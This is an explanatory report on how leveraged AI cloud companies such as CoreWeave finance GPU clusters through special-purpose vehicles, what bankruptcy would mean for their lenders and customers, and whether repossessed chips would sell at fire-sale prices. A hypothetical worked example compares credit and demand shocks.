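# What would happen to the compute market if leveraged AI clouds failed

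## What is a neocloud, and how can one run out of money while its chips are busy?

A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money. Most of the chips are GPUs, the processors (chiefly Nvidia's) that do most AI computation outside Google. Customers pay for compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. They include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, by some counts, Oracle) that also run their own data centers.

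CoreWeave, of Livingston, New Jersey, is the best-documented neocloud because it is publicly traded and publishes its accounts. It started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, accumulated Nvidia GPUs early, and later used them for cloud computing. Nebius is also publicly traded, and Lambda and Nscale are preparing to go public.

A company is in distress when it struggles to pay or refinance its debt, and in default once it breaches a debt agreement. Companies usually get into this kind of trouble by losing customers. But in autumn 2026 CoreWeave had more orders than ever, and the price of insurance against its default implied about a two-in-three chance that it would default within five years.

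### One cluster, from purchase to rent

At the start of December 2026, CoreWeave raised the money for a cluster of Nvidia GPUs whose customer is Meta. The cluster is in Dalton, Georgia, at a data center CoreWeave runs with Core Scientific.

Long-term commitments to pay for capacity are called offtake contracts. CoreWeave's are "take-or-pay", so the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) cites one Meta order already on record, from September 2025, worth up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031. It is not clear from reports of the Dalton loan whether that order backs it.

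Next CoreWeave sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that holds one set of chips, contracts and loans apart from the parent's other debts. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026), a Chinese market report, says the SPV borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at three percentage points over the benchmark rate, with the chips for Meta as collateral. All three big rating agencies rate CoreWeave itself as junk, or below investment grade, but the loan counts as investment grade because Meta's rent will repay it.

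This is a delayed-draw term loan. The cash sits in escrow, CoreWeave draws on it as it buys hardware, and the SPV then repays the debt in installments instead of all at the end. In November, CoreWeave told investors to expect an advance rate (the share of the chips' cost that a lender will finance) of more than 90% on this loan, according to *CoreWeave*, an analysis of the company's filed contracts by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). At that rate, CoreWeave would need to put in less than $500 million of its own alongside $4.35 billion of borrowing. An earlier facility advanced 90% against one class of customer contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against the next, reportedly OpenAI's.

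Once the chips are running, Meta pays rent, the lenders take their share of it first, and the parent company gets what remains.

How much remains depends heavily on the interest rate. Early price talk on the Dalton loan was 7% to 7.5%. Suppose the SPV repaid $4.35 billion in six equal yearly payments (the actual schedule may differ). At 7%, each payment would be about $910 million and total interest would be $1.1 billion. At 16%, roughly what CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded that autumn, each payment would be about $1.18 billion and total interest would be $2.7 billion, with no change in the chips or the rent.

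### Why a full order book does not pay the debt

CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year before. Its operating income, which is revenue minus running costs and the gradual write-down of its equipment, was $207 million. But its interest bill was $846 million, and it ended the quarter with a net loss of $709 million. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reported these figures from the company's results.

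Demand for the chips was not weak that quarter. In August the chief executive, Michael Intrator, had said that prices for the newest Nvidia models were "setting new highs" and that even older ones were renting at prices last seen years before. Fortune (2026) reported his comments alongside a second-quarter interest expense of $640 million and a loss of $626 million. Revenue then grew by more than $1 billion in three months, and the loss also grew.

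A loss of this kind does not by itself cause a default. Writing down a GPU costs no cash in the quarter, so a company can report losses for years and still meet every payment. But the chips really do age, and the cash that corresponds to the write-down is the cash that has to repay the principal. If interest takes it, the firm must borrow again to repay what it owes. CoreWeave's debt stood at $35.6 billion at the end of June and about $46.9 billion at the end of September. (Early in December 金融界 gave a lower figure, about $42.7 billion, without explaining which borrowings it counted.)

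Repaying a loan is harder when it outlasts the customer contracts that fund it. In August CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, while its customer contracts average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). If CoreWeave repaid the principal evenly, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended, and to repay that it would have to rent out three-year-old chips again at whatever price they could then get. Repaying more in the early years would shrink that balance but leave less cash for the parent company in the meantime. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, thinks the problem is general, with GPUs losing value faster than borrowers pay off the loans against them. Whether that is right depends on each loan's schedule and on rental prices, which have moved in both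 directions.

CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay in future, reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from $104 billion in June. At the third quarter's pace, the company would need nine years to work through it. It can deliver faster only by building more capacity, which it has been doing with outside funding. Capital spending came to $14.5 billion in the quarter, four times revenue. Analysts expect it to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and burn more than $27 billion of cash.

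Defenders of CoreWeave regard its backlog as almost as safe as cash. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, a fund that invested in CoreWeave in 2024, told Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider will claw its...*, that the contracts are noncancellable and the customers extremely creditworthy. The creditworthiness of Microsoft and Meta is hard to dispute, but that of OpenAI, another main customer, is less obvious. Three customers supplied 72% of CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue.

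The bigger gap in the argument is that a take-or-pay customer owes rent only on capacity that exists. In the contracts that Cape Fear Advisors read, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering, so a late building or an unfunded chip order can stop the rent from ever starting. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, as saying that "a large revenue backlog is not cash". She adds that neoclouds may never deliver that backlog if lenders pull back. A neocloud with a growing order book must therefore borrow more before the new orders bring in revenue.

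### The squeeze of autumn 2026

Lenders were generous until the summer. In June, Applied Digital, a data-center developer, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% for a site serving CoreWeave. The rate had been 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). CoreWeave (2026) reported raising more than $10 billion in the second quarter from unsecured debt and convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Unsecured debt is backed by the company as a whole rather than by particular chips or contracts.

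The market turned on October 7, when worries about the economy and the scale of AI spending drove a worldwide sell-off in AI-related securities, according to Burns's *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (2026). The Australian neocloud Firmus shelved its share listing within three days of starting to market it. The South Korean neocloud Elice did list, but its shares fell 32% on debut. Nebius borrowed from Citi for 364 days while the junk-bond market was effectively closed to new issues ahead of the US midterm elections, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). The loan gives Nebius more time, but Nebius must replace it within the year.

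CoreWeave's six-year bonds, due in 2032, show the scale of the fall. The company sold them in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to Reuters figures relayed by *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the average junk bond yield at the time at 8.41%, an 18-month high. On November 6 CNBC reported that the 2032 bonds yielded more than 16%, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). On November 25 another CoreWeave bond, due in 2031, yielded 18%.

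These yields show what CoreWeave would have to pay on new bonds of the same kind. It still pays the 9.625% coupon on its existing 2032 bonds, whatever they trade at. If CoreWeave repaid in full, an investor who bought one in October for 77.5 cents on the dollar would earn 15.7% a year by collecting that coupon on a smaller outlay and gaining 22.5 cents at the end. The squeeze therefore left interest on existing fixed-rate bonds unchanged, but it closed off a way to pay for the next data center and, eventually, to replace old bonds as they fall due. CoreWeave's finance chief said in November that the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt "at current yields" through 2027.

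The figure of two in three comes from credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on a company's debt. Late in November Ehsan reported a record annual cost of 13.14% of the sum insured. The market usually assumes that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, so dividing 13.14% by the 60% loss gives a default risk of about 22% a year, or roughly two in three over five years. S&P's figure was 68%. The result depends heavily on the recovery assumption. If lenders would recover only 20 cents, the same price implies about 56%. Sellers of the insurance also charge more than the loss they expect, to compensate for bearing the risk, so the true odds are probably lower than either number. They are still very high for a company that had just more than doubled its revenue.

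Lenders kept offering loans tied to strong customers throughout. In late October, CoreWeave's chip-backed loans traded between about 98 and 99.5 cents on the dollar, while its unsecured bonds traded at less than 80. The Dalton loan then drew more than $10 billion of orders for $4.35 billion of debt, and the banks cut the margin by a quarter of a point. The week the loan priced, the 2032 bonds recovered to 79.25 cents from a low of 71.75, still yielding about 15%. Default insurance became cheaper but still cost more than twice what it had in June.

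The lenders at 7% and the lenders at 15% were assessing the same company, but they have different claims on its revenue. The 7% lenders get Meta's rent first and can take the chips if the rent stops. The 15% lenders, who are the bondholders, get what is left after every such loan. Each new SPV gives its own lenders a claim on another contract ahead of the bondholders, but it also brings in a cluster that the parent could not otherwise have afforded.

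### Who expects failures, and the reply

No default by a sizeable neocloud seems to have become public by early December 2026. *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026), published on November 23 as advice for corporate finance staff, still treated such an event as hypothetical. Defaults by small private firms are harder to rule out, since their loan terms are rarely public and a lender may quietly agree to wait.

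Forecasts of failure are still common. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that 80% of neocloud providers would stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenues would not cover their costs. On October 25 Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" for companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the 200 or more neoclouds (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns*).

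Musk is an interested party, and the contrast he offered was his own company, SpaceX, which had just secured $40 billion of debt to buy Nvidia GPUs. His claim about the debt markets was also too broad, because five weeks later a junk-rated neocloud with no other line of business received more offers for its loan than it could use. The evidence better fits Feeley's version, in which credit goes to borrowers with a source of repayment that does not depend on the price of compute. Meta's advertising income is such a source, and CoreWeave can borrow against it. A neocloud that rents chips by the hour to startups has no similar source of repayment.

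Gartner's forecast is also milder than it sounds, because a firm bought by a competitor has ceased to operate independently even if no lender lost money. The forecast counts firms rather than capacity. If the smallest 160 of 200 companies disappeared, most of the chips might never change hands.

The case for the industry starts with revenue, which more than doubled at both CoreWeave and Nebius. GlobalData puts Anthropic's commitments in 2026 at about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda. CoreWeave can also raise money without selling bonds. It expects about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Intrator told analysts most of the capital for 2027 would come from such prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Goldman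 Sachs analysts argued in October that the market was overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs.

The prepayments are the strongest part of this answer because they come from customers who know their own demand, and $9 billion is about a third of the cash that analysts expect CoreWeave to burn in 2027. But a prepayment is rent paid early, so the same contract brings in less cash later, when payments on the loan against it are still due. Money from Nvidia has another drawback. According to Raveni, when suppliers support their own customers, a slowdown in AI demand could hit chip makers, neoclouds and lenders at once.

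The remaining way to raise money is to sell shares, but this brings in less when the share price has fallen, which is just when a company needs the money. CoreWeave has set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. The whole program would raise about $1.9 billion at the December 3 closing price of $54.62, compared with $6.4 billion at the stock's record close of $183.58. Lambda and Nscale's ability to raise money this way depends on their initial public offerings. GlobalData expects successful offerings to make funding easier across the sector and failed ones to speed up mergers.

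### Credit shock and demand shock

A neocloud can fail in a credit shock, when lenders pull back or charge higher interest while customers still want the chips. It can also fail in a demand shock, when customers want less compute, so rental prices and chip values fall.

At Dalton, a credit shock would change little at first. Meta would keep using and paying for the GPUs, and the SPV's lenders would keep receiving their installments. The parent, however, would be unable to refinance its bonds or fund the next site. Its chips would still earn money, and a buyer with cheaper funding could run them at a profit. The loss would fall mainly on shareholders, unsecured bondholders and projects not yet built.

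A demand shock would take longer to affect capacity rented to Meta, because Meta owes rent until its contract ends. Capacity rented by the hour would lose revenue first, then clusters whose contracts had expired before their debt was repaid, then clusters whose customers could no longer pay. By that stage the collateral would also be worth less, and a new owner with low-cost funding would face the same low rents as the old one.

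Autumn 2026 looks like a selective credit shock. Bond yields rose by more than half while CoreWeave's backlog grew by a quarter and its customers prepaid. But lenders to a chip owner depend on rents several years ahead, and some may have sold because they expect demand to fall. In that case, the bond market has moved before the rental market. Rental prices are a better indicator than bond yields of whether the shock is to credit or to demand.

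A funding shock can also reduce demand for compute. If investors and lenders lose confidence in AI, they may stop funding both neoclouds and the AI developers that rent chips with the money they raise. Developers that lose funding rent fewer chips, which pushes down the price of compute.

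## What happens when an AI cloud defaults on its debt?

A missed debt payment gives lenders rights against the company that borrowed from them, but it does not itself shut down a data center. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing suspends most of those rights while a court supervises a reorganization or sale. A neocloud is usually a group of companies, so the outcome depends largely on which company defaulted and which one runs the chips.

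### From a breach to the bankruptcy court

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in May, covers a loan of up to $3.1 billion to an SPV with two customer contracts. Neither customer has an investment-grade rating, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an investor's analysis of these loans. The lenders finance 71.42% of the hardware's cost, compared with more than 90% at Dalton.

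The agreement lets lenders hold on to cash before the SPV misses a payment. The SPV must keep a reserve equal to the next three months' interest plus the next month's principal. If the reserve falls short, the SPV cannot pass money to its parent. A breach of either customer contract serious enough to allow cancellation triggers a "cash trap", which keeps surplus rent in an account pledged to the lenders. The parent can cover a shortfall in the SPV's income with its own cash. That helps when one customer pays late, but much less in a credit shock, when the parent is itself short of cash.

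If the breach continues, the lenders can waive it, usually for a fee or a higher interest rate. They can also forbear, agreeing not to act on the breach for a few weeks or months while the two sides negotiate. Their harshest option is to accelerate the loan, which makes the whole balance due at once. On the May loan, acceleration in the first year would add a premium roughly equal to the present value of all remaining interest. An SPV that cannot pay one installment cannot pay this larger sum, so lenders accelerate mainly to fix the size of their claim and to go after the collateral.

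A default on one loan can also trigger defaults on others through cross-default clauses. Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a law firm's survey of litigation risks, describes how these clauses could spread a default on one CoreWeave facility to all the others. The May agreement suggests that a default is less likely to spread from the parent to the SPV. Its definition of "material indebtedness" covers the debts of the SPV group and its immediate owner but not the parent's bonds, so a missed payment on those bonds would probably not trigger a cross-default on this loan. The parent's bankruptcy might still put the loan in default, because the parent guarantees it and lenders commonly treat a guarantor's bankruptcy as a default.

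Most lenders would rather negotiate than go to court. A group of banks and funds can give the AI cloud more time to repay a secured loan, or swap part of the loan for shares. Bonds are harder to change because US bond terms normally require each holder's consent to any cut in what that holder is owed. A few holders can therefore refuse and keep their full claims while the rest take a loss.

Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a reorganization plan binds a whole class of creditors, including the holdouts, if the creditors who accept it are more than half of those voting and hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted. The company's managers normally stay in charge, whereas in Chapter 7 a trustee replaces them and sells the assets.

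One expert told Kulp that a failed neocloud's assets "aren't going anywhere" except in the unlikely event of a Chapter 13 bankruptcy. Chapter 13 is for individuals, so he presumably meant Chapter 7. Even in Chapter 7, the trustee could sell a working cluster as a going concern, but would need the court's permission to keep it running until the sale.

### What the automatic stay freezes

A bankruptcy filing triggers the automatic stay, which means creditors must stop collecting old debts and cannot seize collateral or cancel the company's contracts without the court's permission. The company still has to pay for whatever it uses after the filing, including electricity. It cannot spend rent pledged to lenders unless they agree or the court finds that they have other protection.

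Lenders can also demand "adequate protection", which is compensation for any fall in the value of their collateral during the case. For chips, the amount would depend on their assumed useful life. CoreWeave writes its hardware off over six years and Nebius over four, as Data Gravity notes, while the investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry argue for two to three. On $3 billion of new chips, a six-year life means a loss of about $42 million a month, and a two-year life means $125 million. A judge would have to choose between such figures. If the rent could not cover the figure the judge chose, the lenders would have a good case for lifting the stay.

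Aircraft lenders are in a stronger position than GPU lenders. If an airline in Chapter 11 doesn't bring its aircraft debts up to date within 60 days, the lender can generally take the planes. Congress has made no such exception for GPUs, so the chips keep losing value while their lenders argue about depreciation.

A bankrupt company also needs cash to operate. Courts can approve new loans that rank ahead of older unsecured debts, but new lenders usually want collateral. A neocloud's parent has little to offer them beyond the surplus from its SPVs. The court also cannot force existing lenders to advance the undrawn part of a loan, so a bankruptcy filing is likely to stop purchases of new chips even if the installed ones keep running.

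### Why the parent and the SPV can fail separately

The automatic stay protects only companies that file for bankruptcy. An SPV that didn't file with its parent would keep collecting rent and repaying its loan, which is what its lenders want. They usually require the SPV to have an independent manager, who must vote for any bankruptcy filing before it can go ahead.

An SPV is less independent in its day-to-day operations. Under the May agreement, CoreWeave's parent company runs the cluster through a management contract. If the parent went bankrupt, it could ask to drop that contract. It would have little reason to while the SPV was paying it a surplus, but it might if there were no surplus.

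Keeping a healthy SPV out of bankruptcy also has a drawback. Bankruptcy law blocks most clauses that let a customer leave simply because its supplier has filed, but only in the bankrupt company's own contracts. If the SPV's customer may cancel when the *parent* becomes insolvent, an SPV outside bankruptcy could not use the law to stop it. This would be a good reason to put the SPV into Chapter 11 as well.

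The US shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties set a precedent for such a filing in 2009, when it took well over a hundred property SPVs into Chapter 11 with it, many of them up to date on their own mortgages. Lenders asked the judge to throw those cases out. He refused, partly because the SPVs' managers were entitled to consider the interests of the whole group. The usual description of SPVs as "bankruptcy-remote" therefore means only that they are less likely to go bankrupt.

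An SPV can also fail while its parent survives. In November 2022, subsidiaries of the bitcoin miner Iris Energy (now IREN, itself an AI cloud) defaulted on roughly $100 million of loans secured by their mining machines. The lender had only limited recourse to the parent, which kept its sites and continued operating. The Information reports the same concern about AI data-center SPVs, which have no track record and may limit whom lenders can pursue for repayment. CoreWeave's lenders in May addressed this by getting a guarantee from the parent, which reduces their risk but means that an SPV's default could cause the parent to fail too.

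### What lenders can do with a running cluster

Lenders will usually do best by leaving the operator in place while customers are paying. They can collect the rent, charge a higher interest rate and block payments to the parent. This requires no new staff and gives customers no reason to cancel.

If the operator is the problem, lenders can take the SPV's shares instead of its chips. The May loan gives them a claim on both. The SPV's new owner keeps its customer contracts and data-center agreements, unless those contain change-of-control clauses. Lenders can also ask a court to appoint a receiver, an outside manager who runs the property for the creditors' benefit. Quinn Emanuel expects data-center lenders to follow the pattern of a 2024 case over a $149 million office mortgage, in which the lenders' trustee obtained a receiver and moved toward foreclosure.

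Replacing the people who run a cluster is harder than replacing the manager of an office block. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, cites failure rates of about 9% a year for data-center GPUs, which would mean about 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000. Some faulty chips return wrong answers without crashing. McNulty argues that much of the knowledge needed to manage these failures exists only in the operating team's heads. That may be overstated for a standard cluster that another cloud company could take over, but it applies well to a lender with no engineers.

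Lenders can also take the chips and rent them out themselves. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on secured loans, lets a lender sell or lease collateral after a default if it acts in a commercially reasonable way. But that right doesn't give the lender a building or electricity to run the chips. The May lenders therefore also took a claim on the data-center agreements, to the extent that the SPV holds them.

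The best-known reported example of such a right involves xAI's Colossus cluster near Memphis. McNulty wrote in May 2026 that lenders in a $5 billion debt deal of June 2025 could take over Colossus and rent it to other AI companies until they had recovered their money, but no public contract or filing seems to confirm this. Fortune (2025) reported only that the debt could help finance the site. The law firm Davis Polk worked on the deal, and its notices, *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* and *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, describe ordinary secured debt. A takeover clause would be plausible, since Article 9 already gives secured lenders much of the same power.

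Whatever the terms were, they no longer apply, because the debts have been repaid. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share listing, shows that the company, which had merged with xAI, repaid them in March 2026 with a $20 billion unsecured loan. McNulty described the right as current two months later. According to The Star's *Musk's X, xAI to repay US$17.5bil debt in full* (2026), xAI was to redeem the notes at 117 cents on the dollar.

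SpaceX soon chose to rent out the original cluster, Colossus 1. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that Anthropic took all of it, more than 220,000 GPUs, for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Four months of that rent, before running costs, would have matched the entire June 2025 debt. So a second AI company can take over a whole cluster, at least when a solvent owner hands it over. Lenders should not count on getting the same price, because it comes to about $7.80 per GPU-hour, more than three times the H100 rate that Data Gravity gives for March 2026.

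If the borrower is already in Chapter 11, the business is usually sold through the court. The buyer gets it free of old debts, and lenders can bid what they are owed instead of cash. Selling the servers separately is normally the last resort, because it ends the customer contracts and leaves the lenders with used hardware of uncertain value.

### Contracts, leases, data and prepayments

A company in Chapter 11 can keep a contract, transfer it to a buyer or reject it. To keep or transfer a customer contract, it must remedy past defaults and show that it, or the buyer, can perform in future. A buyer that takes a contract must also take on its obligations. It will therefore want contracts priced above the market, and their customers generally cannot use the bankruptcy to get out of them. Contracts priced below the market risk being rejected.

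If the bankrupt cloud rejects a customer's contract, the rejection is treated as a breach that occurred just before the bankruptcy filing. The customer can claim damages, but normally as an unsecured creditor, and it has to find other chips. A customer that validly ended its contract before the filing can still leave. After the filing, a customer whose service has stopped would normally ask the court for permission to terminate.

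A bankrupt AI cloud may also need the licensor's consent to transfer its software licenses. Appeals courts disagree about whether a debtor needs consent even to keep a non-transferable license for its own use, according to *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and CoreWeave's home state of New Jersey, takes the stricter view that it does. Any supplier whose licensed software a cluster depends on might therefore have a say in who runs the cluster.

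A bankrupt AI cloud must decide within 120 days whether to keep a data-center lease, or 210 with an extension, and must pay the rent meanwhile. If it rejects the lease, the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent. With 15 years left at $100 million a year, the landlord could claim roughly $225 million instead of $1.5 billion. But these limits apply to leases of real estate, and many neoclouds occupy their space under other kinds of contract. Of the four site agreements in CoreWeave's May loan, only one is titled a lease. The others are a colocation license and two service agreements, and the owners of those sites could argue for larger claims.

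Customers normally still own the data and model weights they store on a neocloud's machines, but retrieving them takes power, bandwidth and someone to run the system. A lender that seizes servers may also seize disks holding other companies' data. Chafetz and colleagues note that the court may appoint a privacy ombudsman if a sale involves personal information.

Prepayments are less safe. Data Gravity reports that CoreWeave's customers pay 15% to 25% of a contract's value at signing. A buyer that takes over the contract must honor the unused credit. If no buyer takes it over, the customer usually has an unsecured claim against whichever company signed the contract, unless the customer negotiated an escrow account or a lien. Hoffman, a restructuring specialist quoted by Kulp, expects "not too much impact" on customers because the chips keep their underlying value. That seems right in a credit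 shock for a customer using a finished cluster, but a customer that has prepaid for an unbuilt cluster has no chips to rely on.

### What no court has decided

No court appears to have taken a large GPU cloud through this process. In February 2026, Chafetz and colleagues could cite few AI bankruptcies of any kind, and their main example, Builder.ai, was a software business. The rules on the stay, rejecting contracts and court sales are old, and judges apply them in every industry. It is less clear how they would apply to chips, and how fast chips lose value is only one of the open questions.

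Another question is whether the law would treat a chip lease as a lease or a loan. Apollo provided $3.5 billion toward a $5.4 billion deal in which an investment fund bought GPUs and leased them to an xAI subsidiary (Apollo 2026). A similar vehicle for Colossus 2 leases its chips for five years, according to McNulty. Under a true lease, a bankrupt company must soon pay the rent or return the chips. But if the company cannot cancel and the term covers the chips' whole useful life, the law treats the deal as a loan, whatever the parties call it. The owner is then only a secured lender, subject to the bankruptcy stay, and the court can reduce its secured claim to the chips' current value. A five-year deal with no right to cancel would therefore be a loan if chips last two to three years, as Burry estimates, but would pass as a lease if they last six, as CoreWeave estimates.

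The parent's creditors might also try to reach the SPVs' assets. In CoreWeave's May loan, the parent signed the customer contracts and then assigned them to the SPV. Quinn Emanuel expects bankruptcy trustees to argue that the parent got too little for such transfers, or to ask the court to pool the assets and debts of the parent and the SPV. Pooling is rare, and the SPV's lenders could reply that the parent received a new cluster in exchange, but the parent's bondholders would have plenty to gain from trying.

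It is also unclear what counts as a commercially reasonable sale of a working cluster. Data Gravity searched a later CoreWeave loan agreement for terms such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "remarketing" and found none, so the contract would give a judge little help in deciding whether lenders had sold too cheaply.

### A worked example

A hypothetical AI cloud group consists of a parent company and two SPVs. The parent owes $4 billion on unsecured bonds and has taken $0.5 billion in prepayments for clusters it has not built. SPV A owes $4 billion and rents 80,000 chips to an investment-grade customer on a five-year take-or-pay contract. Its loan is much like CoreWeave's $8.5 billion facility of March 2026, which Latham & Watkins (2026) called the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. SPV B rents 40,000 chips to startups. Its hardware cost $2.1 billion, so at the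 May loan's advance rate it owes $1.5 billion. The parent guarantees both loans and runs both clusters.

Power, space and staff cost SPV B 60 cents per chip-hour, or $210 million a year. With 90% of its chips rented at $2.50 an hour, it takes in $788 million a year and has $578 million left after these costs. That is enough to cover its debt payments, which are about $458 million a year to repay $1.5 billion over four years at 8.5% interest.

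In a credit shock, the parent cannot refinance a bond and files for Chapter 11, but both SPVs keep paying their lenders. A buyer values SPV B at $1.8 billion, which is four years of its cash flow discounted at 10%. This example assumes that SPV A is worth $5 billion and the parent's other assets are worth $0.5 billion. Repaying the SPVs' lenders leaves $1.8 billion for $4.5 billion of unsecured claims.

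In a demand shock, SPV B rents only 75% of its chips, at $2 an hour. That leaves it $315 million after running costs, and it defaults. Its lenders call on the parent's guarantee, and the parent files for bankruptcy too. SPV B is now worth $1 billion. SPV A's customer still owes its rent, but the chips will earn less after the contract ends, so SPV A is worth an assumed $4.3 billion. The parent's other assets are worth an assumed $0.2 billion.

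| | Credit shock | Demand shock |
|---|---|---|
| SPV A's lenders (owed $4.0bn) | Paid in full | Paid in full |
| SPV B's lenders (owed $1.5bn) | Paid in full | $1.05bn, or 70 cents on the dollar |
| Left for the parent's creditors | $1.8bn | $0.5bn |
| Claims on the parent | $4.5bn | $5.0bn, including SPV B's $0.5bn shortfall |
| Bondholders and prepaying customers | 40 cents on the dollar | 10 cents on the dollar |
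| SPV A's chips | All 80,000 rented | All 80,000 rented |
| SPV B's chips | 36,000 of 40,000 rented | 30,000 of 40,000 rented |

The table leaves out legal costs and early-repayment premiums, which would reduce recoveries at the parent. Its figures for the demand shock also favor the bondholders, because US courts often let a lender with a guarantee claim its full original debt from the guarantor until the lender has been repaid in full. Under that rule, SPV B's lenders would claim $1.5 billion from the parent, and the bondholders would get about 8 cents on the dollar.

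Even in the demand shock, SPV B's lenders have no reason to switch the chips off. The cluster cannot repay its debt, but it still earns $315 million a year more than it costs to run. With 75% of the chips rented, idling the cluster would save money only if the rental price fell below about 80 cents an hour.

SPV A's lenders look safe in both cases, as long as someone keeps the cluster running. At McNulty's failure rate, about 20 of the cluster's 80,000 chips break every day. If the parent's engineers left and nobody replaced them, the customer could stop paying for capacity it wasn't getting. SPV A owes about $77 million a month on a five-year loan at 6%, and a reserve sized by the May loan's formula would cover about a month and a half of payments. After that SPV A would default, even though its customer was solvent and still wanted the chips.

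## Would repossessed GPUs sell at fire-sale prices?

Lenders that repossess GPUs must rent them out or sell them. A fire sale is a forced sale for less than an asset is worth in its best use, and it happens when the buyers who could put the asset to that use are also short of money. In a credit shock, repossessed GPUs would probably sell at a modest discount, because several of the largest users of AI chips could still pay. In a demand shock, the chips would be worth much less to everyone, and a fire-sale discount would lower the price further.

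No large sale of repossessed AI chips seems to have taken place, so these estimates are based on other kinds of equipment and on rental prices.

### Why forced sales can be cheap

*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1992) argues that companies tend to sell equipment to pay their debts when their whole industry is doing badly. The competitors who would value the equipment most are then also in trouble and cannot borrow to buy it. It goes to outsiders, who offer less because they would have to hire people to run it and worry about overpaying for something they don't understand.

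Repossessed equipment sells at a deep discount only if it has few uses and its usual buyers are in trouble at the same time. A slump among parcel companies barely lowers the price of vans, because plumbers buy them too. If one airline fails while the others are healthy, they will bid against each other for its planes.

*Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) describes how fire sales can feed on themselves. A sale at a low price reduces the value of similar assets held by other owners, whose lenders may then demand more collateral or refuse to renew their loans, which forces more sales. This would probably happen slowly with GPUs. At least one of CoreWeave's loans has no appraisal terms, so a fall in resale prices would not by itself put that loan in default, but it would affect CoreWeave the next time it tried to borrow.

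Data-center GPUs have few uses outside AI and scientific computing, but within AI the same chip can train one company's model and then run another company's chatbot. Newer systems are harder to relocate because Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in liquid-cooled racks of 72, and many older buildings lack the cooling and power for them.

The natural buyers of GPUs are other neoclouds, hyperscalers, AI developers and SpaceX. In a credit shock most neoclouds could not bid, but Meta or Google could. The number of repossessed chips would also be small compared with new production. JPMorgan estimated in June that 23.3 million new AI chips would ship in 2027, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on falling chip rents (Parekh 2026). A lender selling 100,000 chips would add less than half a percent to that. Still, a handful of rich buyers can wait for a low price, especially if they know the lender has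 nowhere to plug the chips in.

### Evidence from aircraft and aerospace plants

In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998), Todd Pulvino tested the theory on used narrow-body jets that US airlines sold between 1978 and 1991. He estimated what each plane should have sold for, given its model, age and sale date, then compared the prices that financially weak and strong airlines actually got.

Airlines with little room to borrow sold planes at about 14% below the average market price. The discount appeared when the industry was depressed and disappeared in good times. These airlines were also more likely to sell to financial institutions, which don't fly planes, and in recessions those planes sold at a discount of about 30%. Strong airlines bought more planes when prices were low.

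Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro found much larger losses in *Displaced Capital* (2001). They followed the equipment from three aerospace plants in Southern California that closed in the 1990s, when military spending was falling. On average, the equipment sold for about 28% of its replacement cost, adjusted for age, and the most specialized items sold at the steepest discounts. For example, the new owner of a wind tunnel rented it to bicycle helmet designers and architects, who had no use for its highest speeds.

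Pulvino's 14% is a discount from the market price at the time, so it excludes any fall in that price. It is the better guide to a credit shock, in which chips keep their value to users but some sellers are desperate. A demand shock for compute would look more like Ramey and Shapiro's 28 cents on the dollar, which includes the loss that comes when an industry needs less equipment. Their sellers were large contractors cutting capacity, with more time to find buyers than a bankrupt company would have.

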